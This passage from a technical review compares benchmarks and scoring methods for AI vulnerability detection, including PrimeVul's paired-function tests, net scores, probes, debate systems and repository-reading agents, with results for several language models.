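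Many reviewers produce a number for each function, such as an estimated probability that it is vulnerable, and flag everything above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Ding and colleagues propose setting the threshold so that the reviewer flags at most 0.5% of the functions that aren't vulnerable, then reporting the share of vulnerable functions it misses. They call this miss rate the Vulnerability Detection Score, and lower is better. In PrimeVul's test, the limit allows 126 false alarms.

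A team with more time to check warnings could accept a limit higher than 0.5%. The best model in Chen and colleagues' experiments wrongly flagged 3.5% of sound functions. In a project with 20,000 functions, that would be about 700 false alarms.

The other test uses the pairs. The reviewer sees the two versions separately and gives a verdict on each, so there are four possible outcomes:

| | Fixed version cleared | Fixed version flagged |
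|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerable version flagged** | pair-correct | both flagged |
| **Vulnerable version cleared** | both cleared | reversed |

For the customer search in the first section, a pair-correct reviewer would flag the version that joins strings and clear the version that passes the name separately. A reviewer that flags any function containing a database query would flag both, so it would catch the vulnerable version, but for a reason unrelated to the flaw.

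### A reviewer that ignores the code

*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) calculates the baseline scores a reviewer could get without reading any code, by flagging each function with the same probability *p*.

The two verdicts in a pair are then independent. The chance of flagging both versions is *p* · *p*, and the chance of clearing both is (1 − *p*) · (1 − *p*). To be pair-correct, the reviewer must flag the vulnerable version, with probability *p*, and clear the fixed one, with probability 1 − *p*. For a reversed pair, it must do the opposite, and the product is the same:

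pair-correct = reversed = *p*(1 − *p*)

F1 follows from precision and recall. The reviewer flags a share *p* of the vulnerable functions, so its recall is *p*. If half of all the functions are vulnerable, as they are in a set of pairs, then half of those it flags are vulnerable too, and its precision is ½. Putting both into the formula gives

F1 = 2 · ½ · *p* / (½ + *p*) = 2*p* / (1 + 2*p*)

For a cautious reviewer, a coin toss and an eager reviewer, the results are:

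| Flag rate *p* | Pair-correct | Reversed | Both flagged | Both cleared | F1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 16% | 16% | 4% | 64% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 9% | 81% | 1% | 64% |

F1 more than doubles from the first row to the last only because the reviewers flag more code, since none of them uses any knowledge of security. At *p* = 1, where the reviewer flags everything, F1 reaches its maximum of 67%. An F1 of 60% on balanced data may therefore reflect no ability to detect flaws.

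Pair-correct doesn't keep rising as a reviewer flags more code, but it also depends on the flag rate. For a reviewer that flags at random with probability *p*, it is highest when *p* is one half and falls towards zero when the reviewer flags nearly everything or nearly nothing. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones. This net score is zero for random flagging at every value of *p*, so a score clearly above zero means that the reviewer responded to the difference between the two versions.

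The net score also equals recall on the pairs minus the false alarm rate. Recall is the share of pair-correct pairs plus the share with both versions flagged. The false alarm rate is the share of reversed pairs plus the share with both flagged. Subtracting the false alarm rate from recall cancels the share with both flagged, which leaves the pair-correct share minus the reversed share.

### The 2024 results for trained models

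Ding and colleagues tested five openly available models, from CodeT5 with 60 million parameters to StarCoder2 and CodeGen2.5 with 7 billion. They first fine-tuned each one, which means training it further, here on functions labelled vulnerable or sound. StarCoder2's results show what happened when they changed the dataset:

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Missed at 0.5% false alarms | Pair-correct |
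|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.26% | 69.14% | 35.23% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.09% | 96.83% | 0.89% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.05% | 89.64% | 2.30% |

StarCoder2 flagged almost none of the functions in the PrimeVul test. Its F1 was 3.09%, lower than the 5.2% a program would get by flagging every function.

Some drop in F1 was inevitable because vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul than in BigVul, which lowers precision. Their rarity does not affect recall, but recall also fell sharply. The pair results imply that the BigVul-trained model flagged 77% of the vulnerable versions in BigVul's pairs and under 2% of those in PrimeVul's. The model had therefore not learned from BigVul how to recognise vulnerable code in general.

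Training on PrimeVul raised the F1 to 18.05%, so bad training data was part of the problem. The remaining gap is harder to explain because the experiment does not separate the effects of several differences between PrimeVul and BigVul. PrimeVul has cleaner labels, no copied test functions, and test code that is newer than its training code.

After training on PrimeVul, all five models missed between 89% and 92% of the vulnerable functions when false alarms were limited to 0.5% of the safe ones. StarCoder2 found 72 of the 695 vulnerable functions, with up to 126 false alarms. All five models were also less accurate than a program that labels every function safe, which would score 97.3%.

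The stricter score would have shown poor performance even on the old data. CodeBERT, one of the smaller models, had an F1 of 62.88% on BigVul, but it missed 81.77% of the functions labelled vulnerable when its false alarm rate had to stay below 0.5%.

Ding and colleagues tried two remedies on UniXcoder, another small model. They increased the penalty for mistakes on vulnerable functions by up to 40 times, in case the model was missing them because they were rare. They also trained the model to make its representations of vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions less alike. Both changes raised F1 by a few points at best, and the miss rate at the 0.5% limit stayed around 90%.

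### GPT-4 and random guessing

Because of the cost, Ding and colleagues tested OpenAI's larger models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, only on the 564 test pairs. One prompt showed the model two solved examples and asked for a bare yes or no. Another asked it to reason in writing before its verdict. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5. The last column, the net score, follows from their figures:

| Reviewer | Pair-correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score |
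|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, two examples | 5.67% | 13.83% | 77.84% | 2.66% | 3.0 |
| GPT-3.5, written reasoning | 6.21% | 4.79% | 83.51% | 5.50% | 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 1.24% | 5.32% | 90.96% | 2.48% | −1.2 |
| GPT-4, two examples | 5.14% | 71.63% | 21.45% | 1.77% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4, written reasoning | 12.94% | 54.26% | 24.47% | 8.33% | 4.6 |
| Random guessing | 22.70% | 26.24% | 26.42% | 24.65% | −2.0 |

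GPT-4 with written reasoning had the best pair-correct score, 12.94%, which is well below the 22.70% for random guessing. Ding and colleagues concluded that even GPT-4 could not outperform guessing on these pairs. That is true of the pair-correct score, but it does not mean that GPT-4 was systematically wrong. A reviewer that consistently mistook vulnerable code for sound code, and sound code for vulnerable code, would reverse a large share of the pairs, and GPT-4 reversed far fewer than the random guesser.

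GPT-4 scored low because it usually gave both versions in a pair the same verdict. When it wrote out its reasoning, it flagged both versions in 306 of the 564 pairs and cleared both in another 138, so it could be right about both in only the remaining 120. The random guesser gave different verdicts in 267 pairs and got nearly half of those right by chance, so it scored higher.

GPT-4 gave the two versions different verdicts in 120 pairs, and was right in 73 and wrong in 47. Guessing would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time, so GPT-4 probably picked up something about the flaws, though very little. It flagged 67% of the vulnerable versions and 63% of the fixed ones, and a reviewer with those rates would be of almost no use for checking whether a fix had worked. The rule-based scanners that Tang and colleagues tested also flagged fixed files about as often as vulnerable ones.

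The two GPT-4 rows also show how misleading F1 can be. GPT-4 judged 29 pairs correctly with the prompt that included two examples and 73 with the prompt that asked for written reasoning. Yet F1, calculated from the same verdicts, fell from 61% to 58% because GPT-4 flagged less often. Both F1 scores are below the 67% that a reviewer would get by flagging everything.

Wrong labels cannot explain the poor scores. Even if 14% of the vulnerable labels were wrong, as the less accurate of the two labelling rules suggests, a perfect reviewer would still get most pairs right. The 63% false alarm rate, however, applies only to newly repaired code, which closely resembles its vulnerable version. The pairs do not measure how a reviewer does on ordinary sound code, where it could do better.

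The published script also limits each of GPT-4's answers to 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. Seven newer models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested in 2026 had more room but still got only 7% to 18% of a sample of the pairs right. Ding and colleagues suspected that the task might be impossible for many functions without the surrounding code. Nobody has measured how well human experts do on the same pairs, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

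## What newer models achieve on a single function

GPT-4 is several generations old by now. Researchers have since tried many ways of getting a better verdict from a model that sees only one function:

- A trained classifier has learned from functions labelled vulnerable or sound. It outputs a probability and gives no reasons.
- A yes/no prompt asks a general-purpose model for a bare verdict.
- A prompt for written reasoning makes the model work through the code first. For the customer search in the first section, the model might note that `name` comes from the visitor and ends up inside the query string, and then answer "vulnerable".
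- A prompt for findings asks for a list of flaws instead of a verdict, often with a justification for each. An empty list clears the function.
- A second model can check the findings and reject weak ones.
- In a debate, several models argue about the function until they agree or one of them rules.

Writing out its reasoning can help a model because the text becomes part of the context for its next tokens, so its verdict can build on intermediate steps.

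### One test for 68 models

In September 2026, Cichoń and Dmitruk published the broadest comparison so far. They gave every model the same prompt, which asked for a verdict on the first line, followed by a short justification. Each model judged each function three times, and they used the majority verdict.

The researchers used six sets of pairs. They drew 200 pairs each from PrimeVul, VulnPatchPairs, PairVul and JitVul, which all come from security fixes in open-source projects. SecLLMHolmes, described below, supplied 33 pairs. The sixth set was 1,000 pairs drawn from a pool of 5,705 from several sources. The researchers tested seven models on all six sets, and 61 open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters on only the pooled set.

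On PrimeVul, pair-correct ranged from 7% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder to 18% for Grok 4.3. Claude Opus 4.8 got 9% and GPT-5.2 got 8%. The pooled set is larger, so its figures are more precise. Recall and the false alarm rate follow from the published outcomes:

| Model | Recall | False alarm rate | Pair-correct | Reversed | Net score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.3 | 78.4% | 56.7% | 25.4% | 3.7% | 21.7 |
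| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.0% | 55.2% | 17.7% | 1.9% | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.3% | 71.7% | 17.3% | 4.7% | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% | 55.5% | 20.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 83.8% | 11.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 51.3% | 44.5% | 10.2% | 3.4% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.6% | 73.0% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 2.6 |

GPT-5.2 caught 93% of the vulnerable functions but flagged 84% of the fixed ones. It had the highest or joint highest F1 on five of the six sets, yet it never ranked above fifth by pair-correct. Qwen3-8B, a small model, beat Claude Opus 4.8 on pair-correct but reversed about six times as many pairs, so luck explains much of its apparent lead. Averaged over the six sets, the net score was 11.4 for both Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.8, 9.0 for Qwen3-8B and 5.6 for GPT-5.2. With 200 pairs per set, differences of about three points between models could be due to chance.

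For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is the score expected from random flagging. All 37 were among the smaller open models.

These models' verdicts do depend on the code, but mostly on what the two versions of a function have in common. A function that looks risky before the fix usually still looks risky after it. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 63% of all functions in the pooled set. If its two verdicts in each pair had been independent, it would have flagged both versions in about 40% of the pairs and cleared both in about 14%. Instead, it flagged both in 53% and cleared both in 27%. For 64 of the 68 models, the two versions got the same verdict more often than they would have if the verdicts were independent, and three of the other four models flagged nearly every function.

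Cichoń and Dmitruk checked whether their test setup had lowered the models' scores. In case their own program had misread the answers, they had other models extract the verdicts, which changed pair-correct by 0.1 points for the median model. They also tested GPT-5.2 on 90 pairs with PrimeVul's old limit of 1,024 tokens per answer and with a limit of 32,768. The longer limit added 2.2 points, which is within the noise, so short answers probably don't explain the low scores.

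The prompt is a more serious concern because it asked for the verdict first, so a model without a separate reasoning stage had to decide before writing any analysis. Of the 15 open models with a net score above 5, 14 reasoned before the verdict, compared with fewer than 40% of all 61 open models. This suggests written reasoning helps, but 11 of the 15 belong to the Qwen family, so something else about those models may be responsible.

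The false alarm rates above also apply only to newly repaired code. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) measured false alarm rates between 10% and 50% on a different collection of C, Java and Python functions. It tested six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Information inside the model

A model may detect the difference between two versions of the code and still give a wrong verdict. As it reads code, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, and uses them to produce its answer. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the activations, can show whether they contain information that the answer leaves out.

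Cichoń and Dmitruk averaged the activations over all tokens of a function, which gives one list of numbers **a**, and trained a list of weights **w** to turn it into a score:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

The probe gets a pair right if it scores the vulnerable version higher than the fixed one. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers always tested the probe on projects that were not in its training data.

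For six open models, the probe ranked 81% to 82% of the pairs correctly. The models' own written verdicts, scored the same way with ties counted as half, got 50% to 57%. The probability that the models gave to the word "yes" did no better, at 45% to 55%.

Much of the probe's success could have come from code length. Fixes usually add code, and the fixed version was longer in 87.5% of the pairs, so labeling the shorter version vulnerable beats every probe. The researchers also tested 564 pairs whose versions differed in length by less than 5%. The median probe across 67 models still ranked 78% of these pairs correctly, compared with 64% for a classifier that only counted words and symbols.

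On 125 pairs in which the fix had made the function shorter, the probe's median was 55%, close to guessing. So the probe had learned to recognise code that fixes add, presumably things like extra checks, rather than vulnerability in general. It might well misclassify the fix to the customer search, because that fix shortens the function.

Ranking two versions of a function is also easier than reviewing new code, where the reviewer sees only one function and must decide whether its score is high enough to flag. Lbath and Amini (2026) tested this harder task in *REVA* with three open models from 2026: Muse-Glimmer-30B, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash. They trained a more elaborate probe on PrimeVul's 3,789 training pairs. The model read each function along with some related code, Semgrep warnings and a description of the module's likely threats.

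On the 435 test pairs, the probe had a pair-correct rate of 20% to 22%, a net score of 18 to 20, and a false alarm rate of about 40%. When Lbath and Amini asked the same models for a yes or no answer using the same prompt, only about 51% of the answers were right. Leaving out the surrounding information did not significantly change the probe's results, so most of the signal came from the function itself.

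This confirms that activations can support better verdicts than the models give when asked directly. But Lbath and Amini did not report separately on fixes that remove code, so their probe may also rely on signs of an added check. The probe was about six points less accurate on the test set, which has newer code, than on the older functions in the validation set.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and lists of findings

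In April 2026, ZeroPath, a company that sells a code scanner, ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the 435 PrimeVul test pairs (Walker, 2026, *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*). It used four prompts, each asking for a list of flaws in each function. One required no justification, one a limited justification, and one an extensive, structured justification. The fourth also required the model to submit its findings to a second model and then revise or drop them.

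PrimeVul scores only the verdict, so a model gets credit for flagging the vulnerable version even if the code it identified as flawed is harmless. ZeroPath used roughly the same rule, counting a pair as correct if the model listed at least one flaw in the vulnerable version and none in the fixed one. It also used two stricter measures. The first counts a correct pair only if every finding in the vulnerable version concerns the flaw in the CVE record. The second counts pairs in which the model found that flaw in the vulnerable version and did not report it in the fixed one, whatever else it listed.

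Claude Opus 4.6 itself judged which findings matched the CVE, given the CVE record and the fix. A security researcher checked 52 of these decisions by hand and agreed with 98% of them.

Most figures below are medians of three runs. The net score is approximate because it is calculated from the shares of vulnerable and fixed functions with findings.

| | No justification | Limited | Extensive | Extensive, with second model |
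|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pair-correct | 13.6% | 19.3% | 20.1% | 23.2% |
| Pair-correct, all findings about the known flaw | 8.7% | 14.5% | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Known flaw found | 27.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 28.5% |
| Vulnerable functions with findings | 63.4% | 52.2% | 54.6% | 57.2% |
| Fixed functions with findings | 52.4% | 36.6% | 37.7% | 43.2% |
| Net score | 11.0 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 14.0 |
| Pair correct in all three runs | 10.1% | 15.2% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
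| Pair correct in at least one run | 17.9% | 24.1% | 26.9% | 40.2% |

Asking for justification helped. Even the limited version cut the share of fixed functions reported as flawed from 52% to 37%, while the share of known flaws found fell by only two percentage points.

The second model is a more doubtful improvement. It had the highest pair-correct score, but the net score fell because the number of reversed pairs rose by more than the number of correct ones. The results also became much less stable, with 40% of the pairs right in at least one run but only 11% in all three. Part of the gain in pair-correct therefore looks like extra randomness, which can raise that score without any better understanding of the code.

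The model reported flaws in more than half of the vulnerable functions but identified the known flaw in little more than a quarter. Some of the other findings may be real flaws that nobody has reported. But in 16% to 27% of the pairs, the model reported something in the fixed version that it had not reported in the vulnerable one. As Walker points out, it is implausible that so many security fixes introduce new flaws.

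Walker also argues that the model did better than human reviewers, because they had missed every one of these flaws. That comparison is unfair, since the test leaves out the flaws they caught.

Opus 4.6 did much better here than the newer Opus 4.8 did in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test, where Opus 4.8 got 9% of the PrimeVul pairs right, with a net score of 5. The tests used different prompts, scoring and samples, so they cannot show which model is better, but they suggest that how a model is prompted can matter more than its version.

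### Verdicts that change with harmless details

A reviewer should give the same verdict on the same code, and on code that differs only in ways that don't affect security. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduces SecLLMHolmes, which tests this with 228 pieces of code in C and Python. The researchers wrote 48 by hand, in vulnerable and fixed pairs, took 30 from real projects, and made 150 altered versions. They tested eight models with 17 prompts and compared the models' reasons with explanations written by security experts.

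Harmless changes, such as different names, led to wrong answers in 17% of cases for GPT-4 and 26% for Google's PaLM 2.

Verdicts on the same code also varied. One of the vulnerable functions reserves four bytes of memory for each character of its input, but an ampersand takes up five, so a long string of ampersands causes an overflow. Ullah and colleagues asked GPT-4 about this function ten times with each of several prompts. It never found the flaw when they asked a plain question, but it found it in six of the ten runs when they also told it that it was a helpful assistant.

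The models also had trouble with fixed code. In one example, one function builds an SQL query and its parameters, and another passes the query and the parameters to the database separately. None of the models recognised this as safe, although it is the same method used in the corrected customer search, split across two functions. Every model sometimes described the code correctly but gave the wrong verdict.

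All of these models are obsolete, but *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in eight newer ones. The researchers changed only the text accompanying the code. Rewording the task had the largest effect, shifting the models' flagging by 33.2% on average. Information about an earlier analysis shifted it by 23.5%, and information about the code's author by 18.4%.

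Recall and the false alarm rate moved by nearly the same amount, so precision hardly changed. A more alarming prompt makes a model flag more code, both vulnerable and safe, and models that switched their answer to "vulnerable" often couldn't identify the actual flaw. Recall measured with a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of a model's ability unless the false alarm rate is reported with it. The net score is less sensitive to the prompt because it subtracts the false alarm rate from recall.

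### Training, debate and extra information

Special training has so far helped less than one might expect. Peng, Lin and colleagues re-ran eight trained classifiers on the PrimeVul pairs and got pair-correct scores of 4% to 9% (*Three Heads Are Better Than One*, 2026). The seven security-tuned language models in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test had net scores between −3 and 4.

One of those seven is a version of Qwen3-4B from the OpenVul project, trained by rewarding good answers. Cichoń and Dmitruk report that such training raised the model's score on OpenVul's own pairs from 7.5% to 21.1%. On the pooled pairs, the trained model flagged 96% of all functions and had a net score of 3, compared with 10 for the ordinary Qwen3-4B. The training evidently did not carry over well to the pooled pairs, though an unfamiliar prompt may explain part of the drop.

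Dahiya and colleagues report a better result for a specialised model, with a false alarm rate of 9.7% and a precision of 90%. They argue for building such models, and it would be useful to test this one on pairs.

Debate has a clearer effect. In VulTrial, copies of GPT-4o play a prosecutor, a defender, a judge and a jury. According to Wang and Huang's *Security Is Relative*, VulTrial got 81 of the 435 PrimeVul pairs right, while GPT-4o with ordinary written reasoning got 40. Fine-tuning raised VulTrial's total to 96. But *AEGIS* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that additional rounds made VulTrial more than 15% worse, because the models kept conceding points to one another without new evidence.

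The systems with the highest scores also give the model more information than the function alone. *VulTriage* (2026) adds descriptions of weakness types and facts about how data moves through the function. AEGIS, the system built by Fang and colleagues, traces suspicious values into other files. ReasonVul, from Peng and colleagues, has three different models debate. One of them receives relevant rules from a standard for secure C code, and another receives a similar past vulnerability with its fix. Wang and Huang's system, Phoenix, goes furthest. The table compares results on the PrimeVul test pairs, with net scores calculated from the published figures:

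| Reviewer | Information besides the function | Pair-correct | Net score | Source |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| MoEVD, the best of eight classifiers | Labelled training functions | 9.0% | 7.3 | Peng and colleagues |
| VulTrial | None | 22.1% | 10.3 | Peng and colleagues |
| REVA's probe, GLM-5.3-Flash | Labelled training pairs, module context | 22.3% | 20.0 | Lbath and Amini |
| VulTriage, GLM-5.3-Flash | Weakness descriptions, data-flow facts | 26.0% | 18.4 | Lbath and Amini |
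| AEGIS | Related code from the repository | 28.0% | – | Fang and colleagues |
| ReasonVul | Coding rules, past fixes | 40.0% | 39.5 | Peng and colleagues |
| Phoenix | The fix, the CVE description, the commit message | 64.4% | about 63 | *Security Is Relative* |

Phoenix's 64.4% looks like a breakthrough until one sees how the system works:

1. A model receives both versions of the function, the CVE description and the developer's commit message. It cuts both versions down to the part that matters for the flaw.
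2. Another model compares the shortened versions and writes a specification that the fixed version satisfies and the vulnerable one violates.
3. A third model receives one version at a time and decides whether it meets the specification.

For the invoice function in the first section, the specification might say that a customer must never receive another customer's invoice, but anyone who writes that has already found the flaw. A reviewer of new code cannot work this way, because no fix exists yet.

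Wang and Huang reply that the model in the last step never sees the two versions together, and that in real projects the specification could come from tests, security policies or human experts. Using those sources is a reasonable proposal for a product, but they did not test it. Without the specification, Phoenix got 19.9% of the pairs right, and the code it reviewed had still been shortened using the fix.

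The experiment still suggests that much of the difficulty lies in working out what to check. The judging model has only 9 billion parameters, yet it did far better than much larger models once it was told what to check. The SecLLMHolmes results also support this. Its prompts name the type of weakness to look for, and with the best prompt GPT-4 judged 43 of the 48 hand-written examples correctly, which means it got at least 19 of the 24 pairs right. Cichoń and Dmitruk's prompt did not name a weakness, and their seven newer models got between 6% and 24% of the SecLLMHolmes pairs right. Their selection also included real code, which is harder, but the gap is very large.

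Even with the specification, Phoenix flagged 97 of the fixed functions. Wang and Huang judged that 17 of those warnings identified real problems. In one case, from the emulator QEMU, the fixed code contains a developer's note that a check for short buffers is still missing.

Wang and Huang also found pairs of nearly identical functions with opposite labels. In the programming language mruby, the same code appears once as the fix for one CVE and once as the vulnerable version for another. A reviewer that sees only the function cannot match both labels. They found ten such pairs in the test set, which lower the highest possible score only slightly.

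ReasonVul is the more interesting result because it doesn't use the fix. Its recall was 80% and its false alarm rate 40%, and it reversed only about 2 of the 435 pairs. Peng and colleagues say that the debate correctly resolved 72% of the disagreements among the three models, while majority voting would have resolved about 9%. The 9% figure is hard to believe, because with three yes/no verdicts it means that the lone dissenter was right about 91% of the time. Siding with the dissenter would then have been more accurate than the debate.

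Published scores for multi-agent systems can't always be reproduced. The VulTriage paper reports a pair-correct score of 33.8% with GPT-4o, but Lbath and Amini got only 14%, 16% and 26% when they ran the released code with three newer open models. VulAgent dropped from a published 26.6% to between 13% and 20%, partly because functions on which it reached no verdict were counted as not vulnerable. The re-runs used different models from the original tests, so they don't prove the original figures wrong, but they show how much these systems depend on the underlying model.

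### Memorised answers and the latest models

PrimeVul's functions and their fixes are public, so newer models may have seen them in training. Such exposure probably did little to improve the bare verdicts, since a model that had memorized which version was fixed would have a much higher net score. It also doesn't easily explain why VulTrial beat plain GPT-4o, since both use the same model, though VulTrial's longer discussion might elicit more memorized material.

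ReasonVul's collection of past fixes could also leak test answers. Peng and colleagues removed every example that also appears in the test, but a similar function with the same repair could remain.

A cleaner test would use only flaws published after the model's training ended. Ullah and colleagues did this in 2023 with 15 vulnerabilities from four projects, including Linux. All the models made mistakes and often flagged the fixed versions as vulnerable. Lbath and Amini plan a similar test for their probe.

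As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published results on the PrimeVul pairs for GPT-6 or Claude 5 models. The newest closed models with published scores are Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, so the figures may understate what the best current models can do. In Lbath and Amini's test, the most recent open models still performed close to chance when asked for a direct verdict.

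## Reviewers that can read the whole repository

Most of the reviewers described so far saw one function at a time. Risse and colleagues object that such tests usually don't give a reviewer enough information to judge whether a function is vulnerable, because many functions are vulnerable only when the rest of the program uses them in certain ways.

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, audited labels in BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul and confirmed that 151 functions were vulnerable. Two researchers examined each of these by hand and found that none of the flaws could be established from the function alone. Nearly always, whether the function was vulnerable depended on what another function did or on which values the callers passed in. For example, a function in the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite divides by `num_splits` and crashes if that number is zero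 (CVE-2021-29599). If every caller had already ruled out zero, there would be no vulnerability.

The researchers also took 90 functions labelled sound and tried to invent a program in which each would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82.

This standard is strict because it requires certainty. The string-joined customer search from the first section would also count as depending on its context, yet a reviewer would be right to flag it. The researchers also made dependence on callers more common by counting the function, not its caller, as vulnerable when the missing check could have gone in either. So the result limits how certain a verdict on a single function can be, but such verdicts can still be better than guesses. ReasonVul's net score of almost 40 on the PrimeVul pairs, without any surrounding code, also suggests this.

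### Giving the reviewer more code

If missing context is the main problem, supplying it should raise scores. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, using a framework called CORRECT. They supplemented each function with the functions it calls, down to two levels, and the relevant types and global variables. The added code averaged about eight times the length of the function.

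One of their examples, CVE-2017-7875, shows how this can prevent a false alarm. The fixed function requests memory through a helper called `erealloc` and uses the result without checking it. GPT-4o, shown only this function, flagged the code on the assumption that the helper could fail and return nothing. But the helper ends the program if it fails, so that cannot happen.

Without the added code, most of the 13 models were correct 50% to 55% of the time. With the added code, DeepSeek-R1 reached 67%, and its pair-correct score was 37%. On balanced pairs, 67% accuracy corresponds to a net score of 34, well above the scores of plain models in the previous section. Even so, DeepSeek-R1 missed about half of the flaws.

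Context accounts for only part of the improvement. Li, Xu and colleagues used their knowledge of each flaw to select the context, and marked the relevant statements in the code. They also changed the scoring. If a model flagged a fixed function for a reason other than the known flaw, they told it to disregard that reason and look again, up to four times. A reviewer of new code gets none of this help, so the results probably overstate how much context would help it.

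They inspected 21 fixed functions that DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged but DeepSeek-V3, a model without a separate reasoning stage, had cleared. DeepSeek-R1 overlooked the fix in only two. In the other 19, it discussed the fix but wrongly judged it insufficient.

JitVul, a benchmark built from 879 of PrimeVul's vulnerabilities, tests context without such hints. Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, compared three kinds of reviewer. One saw only the function. Another also received up to five related callers and called functions, which a program had chosen by their textual similarity. The third was an agent that could look up callers, called functions and definitions as it saw fit. Each ran with four prompts, and the table gives the range of pair-correct scores:

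| Reviewer | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|
| Function alone | 3.4–11.8% | 1.0–17.6% |
| Function with a fixed selection of related code | 2.1–7.3% | 1.0–18.8% |
| Agent that looks up code | 12.6–20.2% | 17.6–19.1% |

The fixed selection didn't help consistently, and with GPT-4o-mini it mostly worsened the results. The agents scored higher with every prompt, but with GPT-4o the advantage nearly disappeared once the other reviewers had good prompts. All these scores are below the 25% expected from tossing a coin. Yildiz and colleagues also found that reversed pairs typically became more common as pair-correct rose, so part of the agents' gain may come from giving the two versions different verdicts more often rather than from understanding the flaw.

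### How an agent reviews a change

At each step of an agent's loop, the model writes a request, such as a search for a function's name. The software around the model runs it and adds the result to the model's context. The loop ends when the model gives a verdict or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

Suppose a developer's change adds the unfixed invoice function from the first section to the web shop. An agent might review it like this:

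1. It reads the change and notes that `get_invoice` returns any invoice whose number it receives.
2. It searches the repository for callers and finds `invoice_page`, which takes the number from the visitor's request.
3. It looks for a check in `invoice_page`, in the shop's login code and in similar functions, such as the one that shows orders.
4. It forms a suspicion that a logged-in customer could read another customer's invoices.
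5. It traces the invoice number from the request to the database, to see whether anything along the way compares it with the customer's account.
6. It writes a finding that gives the location, the path, the harm and a possible fix. If it has found a sufficient check, it clears the code instead.

In practice, agents go back and forth between these steps. What they find can settle the case either way. The caller might look like this:

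```python
def invoice_page(request, db):
    require_owner(db, request.session, request.args["id"])
    return get_invoice(db, request.args["id"])
```

If `require_owner` checks that the invoice belongs to the logged-in customer, this page is safe. But the agent has to open the function to find out, because despite its name it might only check that somebody is logged in. There may also be a second caller, perhaps a page for downloading invoices, that doesn't use `require_owner`.

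*DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) describes a real flaw of this kind in invenio-drafts-resources, a Python library for managing drafts of records (CVE-2021-43781). The function that publishes a draft did check the user's permission, so it looked protected. But it didn't pass the draft to the permission check, so it checked only whether the user was allowed to publish in general, not whether they were allowed to publish that particular draft. The problem is revealed by code elsewhere in the repository, where the functions for reading, editing and deleting drafts all pass the draft to the check, and the default rule lets any user publish.

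### What the search adds

DREA, Sun and Meng's system, splits the work between two models. A stronger model forms suspicions and gives the verdict, while a small, cheap one searches the repository and reports what it finds. Sun and Meng tested the system on 100 pairs of Python functions with known vulnerabilities, each with the full repository as it stood before or after the fix. They compared it with the same stronger model reading only the function:

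| Model and access | Recall | False alarm rate | Pair-correct | Net score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, function only | 39% | 32% | 19% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, repository | 80% | 45% | 42% | 35 |
| GLM-4.7, function only | 54% | 43% | 26% | 11 |
| GLM-4.7, repository | 59% | 38% | 34% | 21 |
| GPT-5.2, function only | 42% | 25% | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.2, repository | 53% | 28% | 30% | 25 |

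The net score rose for all three models, so the gain didn't come only from flagging more code. This is better evidence that repository access helps than CORRECT's results are, because nobody selected the context in advance. However, the agent still received the function to examine, and the test has only 100 pairs.

How an agent searches also seems to matter. When DeepSeek-V3.2 did its own searching, without the second model, its false alarm rate rose to 64% and its net score was only 9. With the whole file and no search tools, it scored 16. Sun and Meng suggest that too much raw code overloaded the model, which is plausible, although the two-model version also benefited from having a different model do the search. Longer searches did not guarantee success either. The system used an average of 1.7 million tokens on the flaws it missed and 1.2 million on those it found.

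Many of the correct verdicts came with wrong explanations. GPT-4.1 compared the explanation for each correctly flagged function with the CVE record and the fix, and two security researchers agreed with at least 94% of a sample of its decisions. With repository access, DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly flagged 80 functions but explained only 36 of them correctly. If only correctly explained functions count, repository access raised its recall from 23% to 36%, a much smaller gain than the one in the table. GPT-5.2's recall rose from 31% to 36%. A test that scores only the label cannot detect wrong explanations, as *VulnGym* (2026) also points out.

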